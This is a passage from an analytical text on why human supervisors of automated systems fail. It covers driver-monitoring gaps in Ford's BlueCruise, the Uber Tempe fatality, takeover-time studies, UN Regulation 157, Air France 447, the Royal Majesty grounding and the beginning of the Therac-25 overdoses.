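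The conditions were good for an attentive driver. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was visible from 1,300 feet (400 metres) away, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed of 75 mph. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time to miss the Honda. The Ford's driver knew his car, which he had bought new and driven for more than 11,000 miles, and the police saw no sign that he was drunk. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station.

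The car recorded where the driver looked in the last five seconds: 1.4 seconds at the screen, 0.4 at the road, 1.6 at the screen, 0.4 at the road, 1.0 at the screen and 0.2 at the road. He looked at the road for one second in total, split into three glances that were each too short for him to tell that the object ahead was not moving. He told the police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all."

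BlueCruise treated a driver as distracted only after more than five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second look at the road reset the timer. In principle, a driver could watch the road for 4% of the time and still count as attentive. In the last seconds before the crash, none of the driver's looks at the screen came close to the five-second limit, so the software classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, until impact.

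He had also received two warnings for looking away for longer periods, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The second came when the Honda was in plain view about 270 metres ahead. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard needs about 130 metres to stop from 75 mph, so the warning came early enough for him to stop. But a brief look at the road silenced it, and he went back to the screen.

The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, though most of his first look away must have come before those 30 seconds began. It attributed the crash to distraction that stemmed from overreliance. Few people steering by hand at 75 mph would look away for five seconds or more, twice in half a minute, though they too study the map when looking for a charging station. The driver later told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road", and he may have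 believed it because he kept looking up.

### Inside a driver monitoring system

The Ford's driver monitoring system worked in five steps, and other systems based on cameras follow a similar sequence.

1. A camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face, and software estimates the position of the head and the direction of the eyes.
2. The software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central screen, a side window or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
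3. A timer runs while the gaze stays outside that zone.
4. At five seconds the car issues a warning. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, a message appears there, and a chime joins it three seconds later. If the driver is looking anywhere else, the message and the chime come together. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration.
5. If nothing works, the car brakes, either to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

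The last step is a poor minimal risk condition because braking alone leaves a stopped or crawling car in a traffic lane, the kind of obstacle that BlueCruise failed to detect in San Antonio.

Ford could change the rules that cause some of the system's blind spots. These include the five-second limit, the 0.2-second reset, and judging each look separately instead of adding them up.

Other blind spots are harder to remove. A camera can measure where the driver's eyes point but not what the driver is thinking about, so someone who stares at the road while planning dinner passes every check. The system may also record a driver as watching the road when they are looking at something in the same line of sight. After the Philadelphia crash, investigators put a volunteer in an identical car with a phone in his line of sight to the road. Each time he looked at the phone, the software recorded him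 as looking through the windscreen.

The Ford system does not check for drowsiness or drunkenness either. Ford sells a separate feature that detects drowsiness from how a person steers, so it cannot work during automated driving, when a tired driver has the least to keep them awake.

### What the testers require

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) gives its top safety ratings only to new cars with a system that tracks the driver's eyes. Its rules are stricter than those used in the two Fords that crashed.

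| | Ford Mach-E (2022) | Euro NCAP (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected when they add up to 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road needed for a reset | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for the repeated looks |
| Phone in the hand | Not detected | Detected, including in some positions high on the steering wheel |

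With the three-second limit, the San Antonio driver's last warning would probably have come about two seconds earlier. The rule on repeated looks might have mattered more. He looked away for at least 9 of the last 13 seconds, and none of his recorded looks at the road came near the two seconds needed to reset the count, so it would have been at or near its limit. Whether a warning would have sounded in time depends on what he did in the seconds that the car did not record.

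The IIHS began rating partial automation in 2024. Its testers check how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects that the driver is holding an object the size of a phone, and how well it resists attempts to fool its hands-on-wheel check. The IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, so the system that showed weaknesses in San Antonio was one of the better ones on sale.

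Since July 2026 the European Union has required every new car to warn distracted drivers, whether or not the automation is on. The United States has no such rule. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to write performance standards together, but SAE showed little interest. In 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require systems that add up short glances and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. The NTSB also asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars.

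### Whether monitoring improves attention

A camera measures a driver's attention to the road better than a steering wheel sensor, which detects only whether the driver is touching the wheel. The NTSB credits Ford with an improvement for this reason. It is less clear how much the cameras increase attention.

Drivers adapt to the warnings. Homendy described a 2024 study by the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers learned the order and timing of their car's safeguards and did other things in the gaps. A manufacturer therefore cannot tell by counting warnings whether drivers who trigger fewer after a month are paying more attention or have only learned when the chime is due.

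Better automation may also offset the benefits of better monitoring of drivers. A 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, compared earlier and later systems from the same carmaker. The later systems could steer for longer without interruption, and drivers using them spent considerably more time on other activities. NHTSA is still working out how to measure whether monitoring reduces distraction, and presented its first results in November 2025.

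The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes show that a camera can work exactly as its makers intended while the driver fails to see the hazard ahead. None of this shows that monitoring is useless, because investigators never see the crashes that a chime prevents.

### A paid supervisor in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. An employee was in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

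| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Reclasses her repeatedly, as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
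| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The software had never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing.

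Uber's engineers deliberately suppressed the braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. When the software calculated that avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or too sudden a change in braking, it did not brake or warn the operator for one second. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The software then braked firmly only if it could still avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

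The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph when the software registered the emergency. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from then on, with a fifth of a second for the brakes to take hold, a rough calculation suggests it would have hit her at about 24 mph instead of 39. She might also have had time to get clear.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its system on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in independent track tests in Britain, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably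 before hitting it.

In an emergency, the car depended almost entirely on its operator. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. This operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The show had started before the car reached the public road and was still running at the time of the crash. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

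The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, its term for overreliance, but that explains only part of it. She set up her phone before she left the garage, so her inattention was a choice, unlike that of a person whose mind wanders after half an hour at Mackworth's dial. Trust in the automation probably helped her decide that this was safe, since she had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times in automated mode and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. But watching television at the wheel was also misconduct, against Uber's rules and Arizona law. Vigilance research offers little help with misconduct, which an employer can deal with if it checks on its operators.

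### What Uber failed to check

When the operator began her training, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, and the other sat beside the driver with a laptop and logged anything unusual. In autumn 2017, Uber fitted tablets that made logging easier. It also gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

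After the change, the remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and she no longer had a colleague beside her who would have noticed the television show.

Uber had a camera pointing at the operator. Its managers could review the recordings but rarely did, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award at the end of 2017. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's checks caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because managers mostly checked when they already suspected a problem, the figures can't be used to estimate how common phone use was, but Uber knew that it happened.

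The NTSB listed the operator's failure to watch first among the causes. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division or safety manager.

Banks, Shaw and Large, in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, argue that designers have an ethical duty to consider how a system affects the person supervising it. They repeat a warning that drivers may be held fully accountable for a system they have no control over. This only partly fits the Tempe operator, because she could have taken control at any time by touching the brake or the wheel. But Uber had designed a car that would not brake hard for Herzberg, then put one person in charge of it and seldom checked what she was doing.

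### Keeping supervisors attentive

For private cars, the easiest change is to add up short glances away from the road, as Euro NCAP does, because the camera is already in the car and only the software's rules have to change. But this would give drivers more warnings to ignore, and it would not help when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

Shared steering deals with the driver's engagement more directly, by letting the driver nudge the car within its lane without switching the automation off. Research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), which the NTSB cites, found that cars with shared steering keep to the centre of the lane less precisely but that their drivers stay more engaged. The NTSB attributes this to drivers feeling the imperfection and so relying on the system less. BlueCruise allows some shared steering, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the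 wheel. Shared steering only has this benefit when drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so a carmaker that wants it has to give up the hands-free driving it charges for.

Employers have more options, and Uber adopted several when it resumed testing in December 2018. It limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, down from 10, with a compulsory break after 2. This should reduce fatigue, but attention can fade in 20 to 30 minutes, so keeping operators vigilant would require rotating them much more often. These limits would not have saved Herzberg, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening, including time in Uber's yard. The San Antonio driver had set out about half an hour before his crash.

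Uber also put the second person back in the car, this time with the job of watching the road as well as logging. If two people each looked away 34% of the time, as the Tempe operator did, and did so independently, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. Their lapses may not be independent, because the two can chat, or each can assume that the other is watching. But few people would watch television for 39 minutes next to a colleague whose job includes watching the road. This remedy adds a second salary to every car, so it suits a test programme better than a taxi service and does not suit private owners at all.

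A camera that lets someone else monitor the operator is cheaper than a second person in the vehicle. Uber's new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Private drivers have no such supervisor, and many would object to an insurer or a carmaker taking on that role.

The remaining approach is to give supervisors something active to do. Homendy cited a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at spotting conflicts between aircraft when they only monitored traffic than when they controlled it, especially in heavy traffic. But some tasks distract supervisors from monitoring. In the 1993 simulator experiments, people were worse at catching the automation's failures when they also had to track the target and manage the fuel, and Uber's tablet drew the operator's eyes off the road. A useful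 task would have to be part of driving, such as steering or calling out hazards.

In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss a more ambitious version called adaptive automation, in which the amount of automation changes during the work so that people do some of it by hand. The 1993 results support this indirectly, since people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability kept changing. A car using this approach would occasionally hand the driving back on an easy stretch of road. The driver would get some practice and a reason to look up, but each handover would carry its own risk.

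## Taking control in an emergency

Even an attentive operator needs time to take control, and a distracted one needs more. Ten seconds is enough in some emergencies but doesn't help in others, because an operator can use the time to get ready or can make the situation worse.

### Six stages

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), divide a driver's takeover into perceiving the alert, processing it, selecting a response, moving the hands and feet back to the controls, and acting. It also helps to treat looking at the road and steadying the vehicle afterwards as separate steps.

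| Stage | What the person does | What delays or spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Registers the alert or the hazard | Sleep, noise, or an alert that appears only on a screen |
| Look | Turns to the road or the instruments | Closed eyes, a film, a text message |
| Understand | Works out what is happening and how fast | Heavy traffic, a flood of alarms, confusing displays |
| Choose | Decides whether to brake, steer or wait | Several plausible options, or a rule learned for a different situation |
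| Act | Gets to the controls and uses them | A phone in the hand, a poor seating position |
| Stabilise | Returns the vehicle to a steady, safe path | Overcorrection, lack of practice |

The stages overlap, and people sometimes do them in the wrong order. A driver can grab the wheel before looking up.

A failed takeover can involve no action, late action or wrong action. The Philadelphia driver did nothing, the Tempe operator steered too late, and the cruise ship's second mate acted promptly but made the swings worse. If nobody acts, the machine has to act instead. If people act late, an earlier alert may be enough. Wrong actions are harder to prevent. More time helps a little, because hurried drivers tend to brake or steer too violently, but someone who has misunderstood the situation may keep doing the wrong thing however much time they have.

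### How long people take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants and obtained 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. They measured takeover time from the alert, or from the appearance of the hazard, to when the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

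The longest takeover time comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they were probably in no hurry. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers given 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds to take over took 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds on average. Takeover time therefore depends on drivers' motivation as well as their ability. Drivers with time to spare use some of it to check their mirrors and settle into their seats.

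Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which is better evidence of cause and effect.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Device in the hand | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster |
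| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of alert each rest on five or fewer studies.

A phone makes drivers slower to take over, partly because they have to move their arms. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this movement took longer than perceiving the alert and thinking about it. Gold, Happee and Bengler's *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) appears to conflict with this. In its models of 753 simulator takeovers, the time budget, the traffic and practice mattered a great deal, and other tasks mattered little. The results may differ because what drivers are holding matters more than what they are thinking about.

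Practice improves takeovers, so the laboratory averages are probably too optimistic. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. A car owner whose last takeover was months ago is more like a participant making a first attempt. Age had no clear effect, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but are more cautious.

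In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no takeover time that holds across situations. In one of their examples, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. They also cite 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, with an average of 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably testers who expected to intervene, so their average is a poor guide to how quickly a customer watching a film would take over. Nearly all the other evidence comes from simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency because nobody can get hurt.

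Recommended time budgets in the reviewed experiments range from 5 to 15 seconds, and many researchers use 7. The reviewers calculated that the recommended budgets exceeded the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds by 6 seconds. Drivers need this buffer because takeover time is measured only up to their first input, and they must still complete the manoeuvre and steady the car.

Liang and colleagues want cars to predict how long each driver will need to take control and add a suitable buffer. They also argue that drivers can be given too much notice, since they may take a very early request for a false alarm. The risk of asking too late is much better established. Liang and colleagues present their curve of the benefits and drawbacks of longer notice as a hypothesis to test, and in one study older people preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15.

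### Why the average misleads

Most drivers take over fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include, drivers talking on the phone took an average of 2.32 seconds to take over after an urgent, audible request, with a standard deviation of 1.29 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, which is common for data with a long tail of slow responses, about 40% of drivers would need longer than the mean, one in twenty would need more than 4.8 seconds, and one in a hundred more than 6.8 seconds.

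If a designer allowed 2.32 seconds, two in five drivers would not take control in time. The published mean response times are also too low because they leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

The speed of a takeover is also a poor measure of its quality. Some researchers measure the time until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues object that this time hardly varies between situations, probably because the movement is largely a reflex. They measure the time until the first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel.

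That is better, but a startled driver can meet either threshold without knowing what is ahead. Several experiments found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but dangerously. A car that gives up control as soon as it detects hands on the wheel may hand over to someone who has reached for the wheel but does not yet know what is ahead.

### An obstacle at 120 metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 metres per second) when it detects a stationary obstacle 120 metres ahead and alerts the driver at once. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs

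30.6² / (2 × 7) ≈ 67 metres

to stop. That leaves 53 metres, which the car covers in 1.7 seconds. The driver has to notice, look, understand, choose and reach the brake in that time.

If nobody brakes, the car reaches the obstacle in 3.9 seconds. The closest time budget in Eriksson and Stanton's review is 4 seconds, for which drivers took control in 2.05 seconds on average. The table also includes two estimates from a statistical model by Zhang and colleagues, for urgent situations in which a driver doing a visual task hears an alert.

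| Driver | Time before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Just fast enough | 1.7 s | Stops in time |
| Average with a 4-second budget | 2.05 s | 41 km/h |
| Visual task, hands free | 2.15 s | 47 km/h |
| Same task, device in the hand | 2.71 s | 73 km/h |
| No response | None | 110 km/h |

The average again doesn't show how much drivers vary. Under the lognormal assumption, about 60% of Yoon's drivers would have braked too late to stop. For 99% of them to stop in time, the car would have to detect the obstacle about 275 metres away.

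The calculation overestimates how quickly the driver can stop, because it assumes full braking from the first touch of the pedal. A driver might do better by swerving, if the next lane is clear. But if the car braked as soon as it detected the obstacle, it would stop with 53 metres to spare. The one-second delay that Uber's engineers built into the Tempe car would use up more than half of the driver's 1.7 seconds. Designers need a strong reason, such as a high rate of false alarms, to make a car wait for a person in such an emergency, and even then the person is unlikely to respond in time.

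### Air France 447

Trained professionals can also take over quickly and respond incorrectly. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report.

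One copilot announced that he had the controls, and he pulled the nose up sharply. This set off a brief stall warning within four seconds of the disconnection. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he eased off but kept climbing. After 46 seconds the stall warning began to sound continuously. He applied full thrust and pulled up again.

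The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and then fell. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, and everyone on board died. The fault that started the emergency made the left-hand speed display wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for about a minute at most. The pilots needed only to hold a suitable nose angle and thrust until the displays were correct again.

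The BEA considered the copilots' surprise normal for any crew. It attributed the pilot's first sharp pull to startle, made worse by his lack of practice at high altitude and the unusual response of the controls. Startle does not explain why he kept pulling. The investigators suggested that he was absorbed in keeping the wings level, was acting on an earlier wish to climb, or had too much to think about, but they could not settle on an explanation.

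The cockpit displays and alarms made the situation harder to understand. The crew got no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. One message listed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilot fear that he was flying too fast. The flight director, a pair of bars showing which way to steer, disappeared and reappeared, and at times its bars indicated that he should raise the nose. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have drowned out the stall warning. The stall warning cut out when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so lowering the nose could set it off again, and at least twice the pilot responded by pulling up.

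Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed there. The more experienced of them had logged 6,547 hours, but in the previous six months he had flown only 204 hours and made nine landings. Bainbridge's worry about fading skills applies here, although the copilots had never practised manual flying at this altitude. An internal Air France study had found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly.

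The BEA examined earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise and found that those crews had not applied the emergency manoeuvre either, so the accident should not be put down to two unusually bad pilots. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. In most cases, though, doing very little was safer than reacting vigorously. The earlier flights did not stray far from their paths, so the sustained climb in the accident was exceptional.

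The industry's safety model assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault, then find the procedure. The BEA pointed out that these defences can all fail at once. The copilots took over quickly by the measures used in driving simulators, but when they lost control of the flight path, they also lost the calm they needed to diagnose the fault.

People still dispute who was responsible for the crash. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal, and fined each €225,000, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The prosecution had focused on poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reported that the court held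 the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the conclusions of the investigating judges who dismissed the case in 2019.

### Asking early, then stopping

Unlike an airliner, a car can signal for help while it is still driving safely, and stop if nobody responds. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires this sequence for cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane without the driver watching (Level 3).

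1. The car issues a transition demand, which is a request to take over. If it can foresee the reason, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough to stop before that point if the driver never responds.
2. It switches off any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else, as UNECE explains in an earlier version of the rule.
3. Within four seconds it makes the warning stronger.
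4. If at least ten seconds pass without a response, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. It turns on the hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes over.

The car can skip the wait if it has a severe fault.

At 110 km/h a car covers 306 metres in ten seconds and needs another 117 metres to stop at the gentler braking rate, so it must be able to drive safely for more than 420 metres after signalling for help. That is too far for the obstacle at 120 metres, so the regulation requires the car to deal with imminent collisions itself, by an emergency manoeuvre.

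Assuming a lognormal distribution, ten seconds is longer than 99% of Yoon's drivers would have needed. It partly addresses Frizell and Weir's complaint that drivers get short notice to take over from Level 3 automation, though it cannot guarantee that the driver understands the situation. Switching off the car's screen is sensible but does not stop the driver from using a handheld phone, which causes a longer delay. Zhang and colleagues would forbid handheld devices wherever a takeover might be urgent.

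The first version of the regulation took effect in January 2021 and covered speeds up to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157*, an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle rules. The entry also lists amendments, in force since January 2023, that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and the minimal risk manoeuvre. At the higher limit, a car travels about 520 metres during the ten-second wait and the stop.

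In June 2026 the commission's vehicle standards forum added a broader regulation when it adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. That regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The forum also amended about ninety older regulations, partly to allow for vehicles without ordinary driving controls, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

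### When stopping is dangerous

Whether a stopped car is safe depends on where it stops. If it stops in its own lane, it becomes an obstacle like the stopped cars in the BlueCruise crashes. In a lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 17 a minute come up behind the stopped car, and each driver has to notice it. Hazard lights help, but less so when the car is just past a bend or the brow of a hill. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in a smoky tunnel may put its own passengers in more danger than if it had kept going.

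Stopping can still be the best choice, for example if the driver is unconscious and the car would otherwise continue past the limits of its software with nobody in control. But it is usually more useful to compare stopping at once with continuing a short distance at lower speed to reach a hard shoulder or an exit. A car may be able to do this with a weak sensor, but losing the ability to detect the lane may make it impossible. Designers therefore need more than one fallback, and the software has to identify which of its abilities it has lost.

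Regulators also need to know where cars stop. *ADS* (2026), a comment by the engineering body SAE on the draft of the new regulation, notes that makers would have to report a failure to reach the safe state, but not conflicts during the manoeuvre or a stop in an unsafe place, a term that the draft did not define. Under such rules, a car that stopped in the fast lane of a motorway would count as a success.

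Regulation 157 lets a driver who wakes up halfway through the automatic stop take over, which is useful if the car is about to halt on a crossing. But this driver has slept through ten seconds of warnings and is likely to be startled to find the car braking with its hazard lights flashing. On an empty, straight road, the automatic stop is probably safer than anything such a driver would do in the first few seconds. The software could require a firm, sustained input before giving up control of the steering, but it might then resist a driver who has seen a danger that it failed to detect.

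## When software misleads the operator

An operator can take over promptly and skilfully and still do harm if the instruments are wrong. The pipeline controllers in Edmonton misread genuine alarms, but in other accidents the display was false or left out something important, and most of the operators' mistakes came from believing it.

### How a fault becomes a human error

These accidents usually begin when a sensor fails or the software enters a wrong state while the display still looks normal. The operator draws a reasonable conclusion from the display, then acts on it and causes harm, or does nothing when action is needed. Viewed alone, this last step looks like operator error, but a designer could have interrupted the sequence earlier with a second sensor, a warning that the data were unreliable, or an independent way to check them.

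Software can mislead people in four main ways, and a single accident often involves several.

| Form | What the operator sees | What the operator concludes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data shown as valid | A normal reading | The reading is true | Therac-25 dose display, 1986 |
| Hidden change of mode | The same screen as before | The automation is still doing the same job | Royal Majesty, 1995 |
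| Masking | Steady performance | Nothing is wrong | Boeing 747SP, 1985 |
| Missing, false or competing alarms | Silence, a familiar nuisance, or many alerts at once | All is well, or a different fault is to blame | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 |

Mode confusion is the operator's mistaken belief about what the automation is doing. It contributed to the 2009 crash at Amsterdam, in which a Boeing 737's autothrottle let the speed fall too low. The radar altimeter on the captain's side, which measures height above the ground, had failed. The crew knew this, and it did not affect their ability to fly by hand. But *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) explains that they did not realise what the false height would do to the autothrottle. The autothrottle cut the thrust, and the cockpit label for this also stood for a different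 behaviour, which the crew would have expected at that point. Boeing's procedures advised against using the associated autothrottle for an approach if the altimeter had failed before the flight, but Boeing did not consider the fault a safety hazard, so it added no training or alerts.

### The Royal Majesty

At noon on 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. About an hour later its GPS receiver lost the satellite signal because the antenna cable had separated at a connector. The ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket at 10:25 the next evening, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains how the crew missed the error for about 33 hours.

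Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate leaves out sideways drift, and the wind and sea were pushing the ship west-southwest. The error grew to 17 miles in about 33 hours, an average drift of half a knot, which is hard to notice on a ship travelling at 14 knots or more.

The receiver signalled the change in four ways.

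| Signal | Why it did not work |
|---|---|
| Chirps like a wristwatch alarm, lasting one second in all | The receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console |
| The letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high | The officers read the coordinates and overlooked the letters |
| A mark in the data stream that the position was invalid | The autopilot's software did not check for the mark |
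| A switch that could set off an external alarm | The installer had not connected an alarm |

Raytheon made the receiver and assumed that other equipment would check the validity mark. STN Atlas made the autopilot and assumed that a receiver without a satellite signal would send blank fields or a position that did not change. The industry's data standard had no code for a receiver that had switched to dead reckoning. The NTSB thought that STN Atlas should have checked the mark anyway, since it claimed to support the standard.

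The autopilot did have a loud alarm for bad positions. It calculated a position by dead reckoning and sounded the alarm if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed log and left out the same drift. The two positions agreed almost perfectly, so the alarm did not sound.

The officers had reason to trust that silence, because when the satellite signal had failed before, the map on the radar screen had jumped and the loud alarm had usually sounded. They had learned to use the alarm as their main check on the receiver, although it was only a backup to the letters on the receiver's screen. They also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but took the coordinates from the receiver, so the chart always matched the radar map.

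Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, was working and showed the ship's correct position when it ran aground. Earlier that evening, the chief officer's radar detected a buoy roughly when and where he expected the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy about 15 miles away. He could not see the buoy in the glare of the sunset, and he did not think he needed to because the map showed the ship on course.

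The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., had more warning. He never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights on Nantucket, high up to the left, and later blue and white water straight ahead, but he did not act on either report. Somebody had left the depth alarm at zero, its setting for harbours. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

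### Automation that hides a growing problem

The Royal Majesty's position error grew steadily, but nothing on the bridge showed this. Automation can also hide a problem by correcting for it. After an engine lost power on the Boeing 747SP bound for San Francisco, the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit and the aircraft began to roll.

Suppose a ship develops a fault that pushes it to one side, and each minute the autopilot needs another 1% of the available rudder to hold course. The ship sails straight for 100 minutes, until the rudder reaches its limit and the ship starts to turn. The crew could have had well over an hour to find the fault, but if they were watching only the heading, their time to respond began when the ship turned. They would also take control with the rudder far over to one side, without knowing why.

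A display of how much of its available control the automation is using would help. In this example, a gauge showing rudder use at 50% and rising would give the crew 50 minutes' notice. They would still have to look at it, and few people study a gauge when the ship is holding its course.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Leveson's *Medical Devices* reports that it massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved different equipment into the beam for each. X-ray treatment used a far stronger electron beam because a metal target had to turn the electrons into X-rays before they reached the patient.

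*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an overdose at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. A man was due to receive 180 rads of electron treatment on his back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, because most patients received X-ray treatment. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e" and pressed return several times to keep her other entries. The screen showed that the machine had verified the settings and that the beam was ready.

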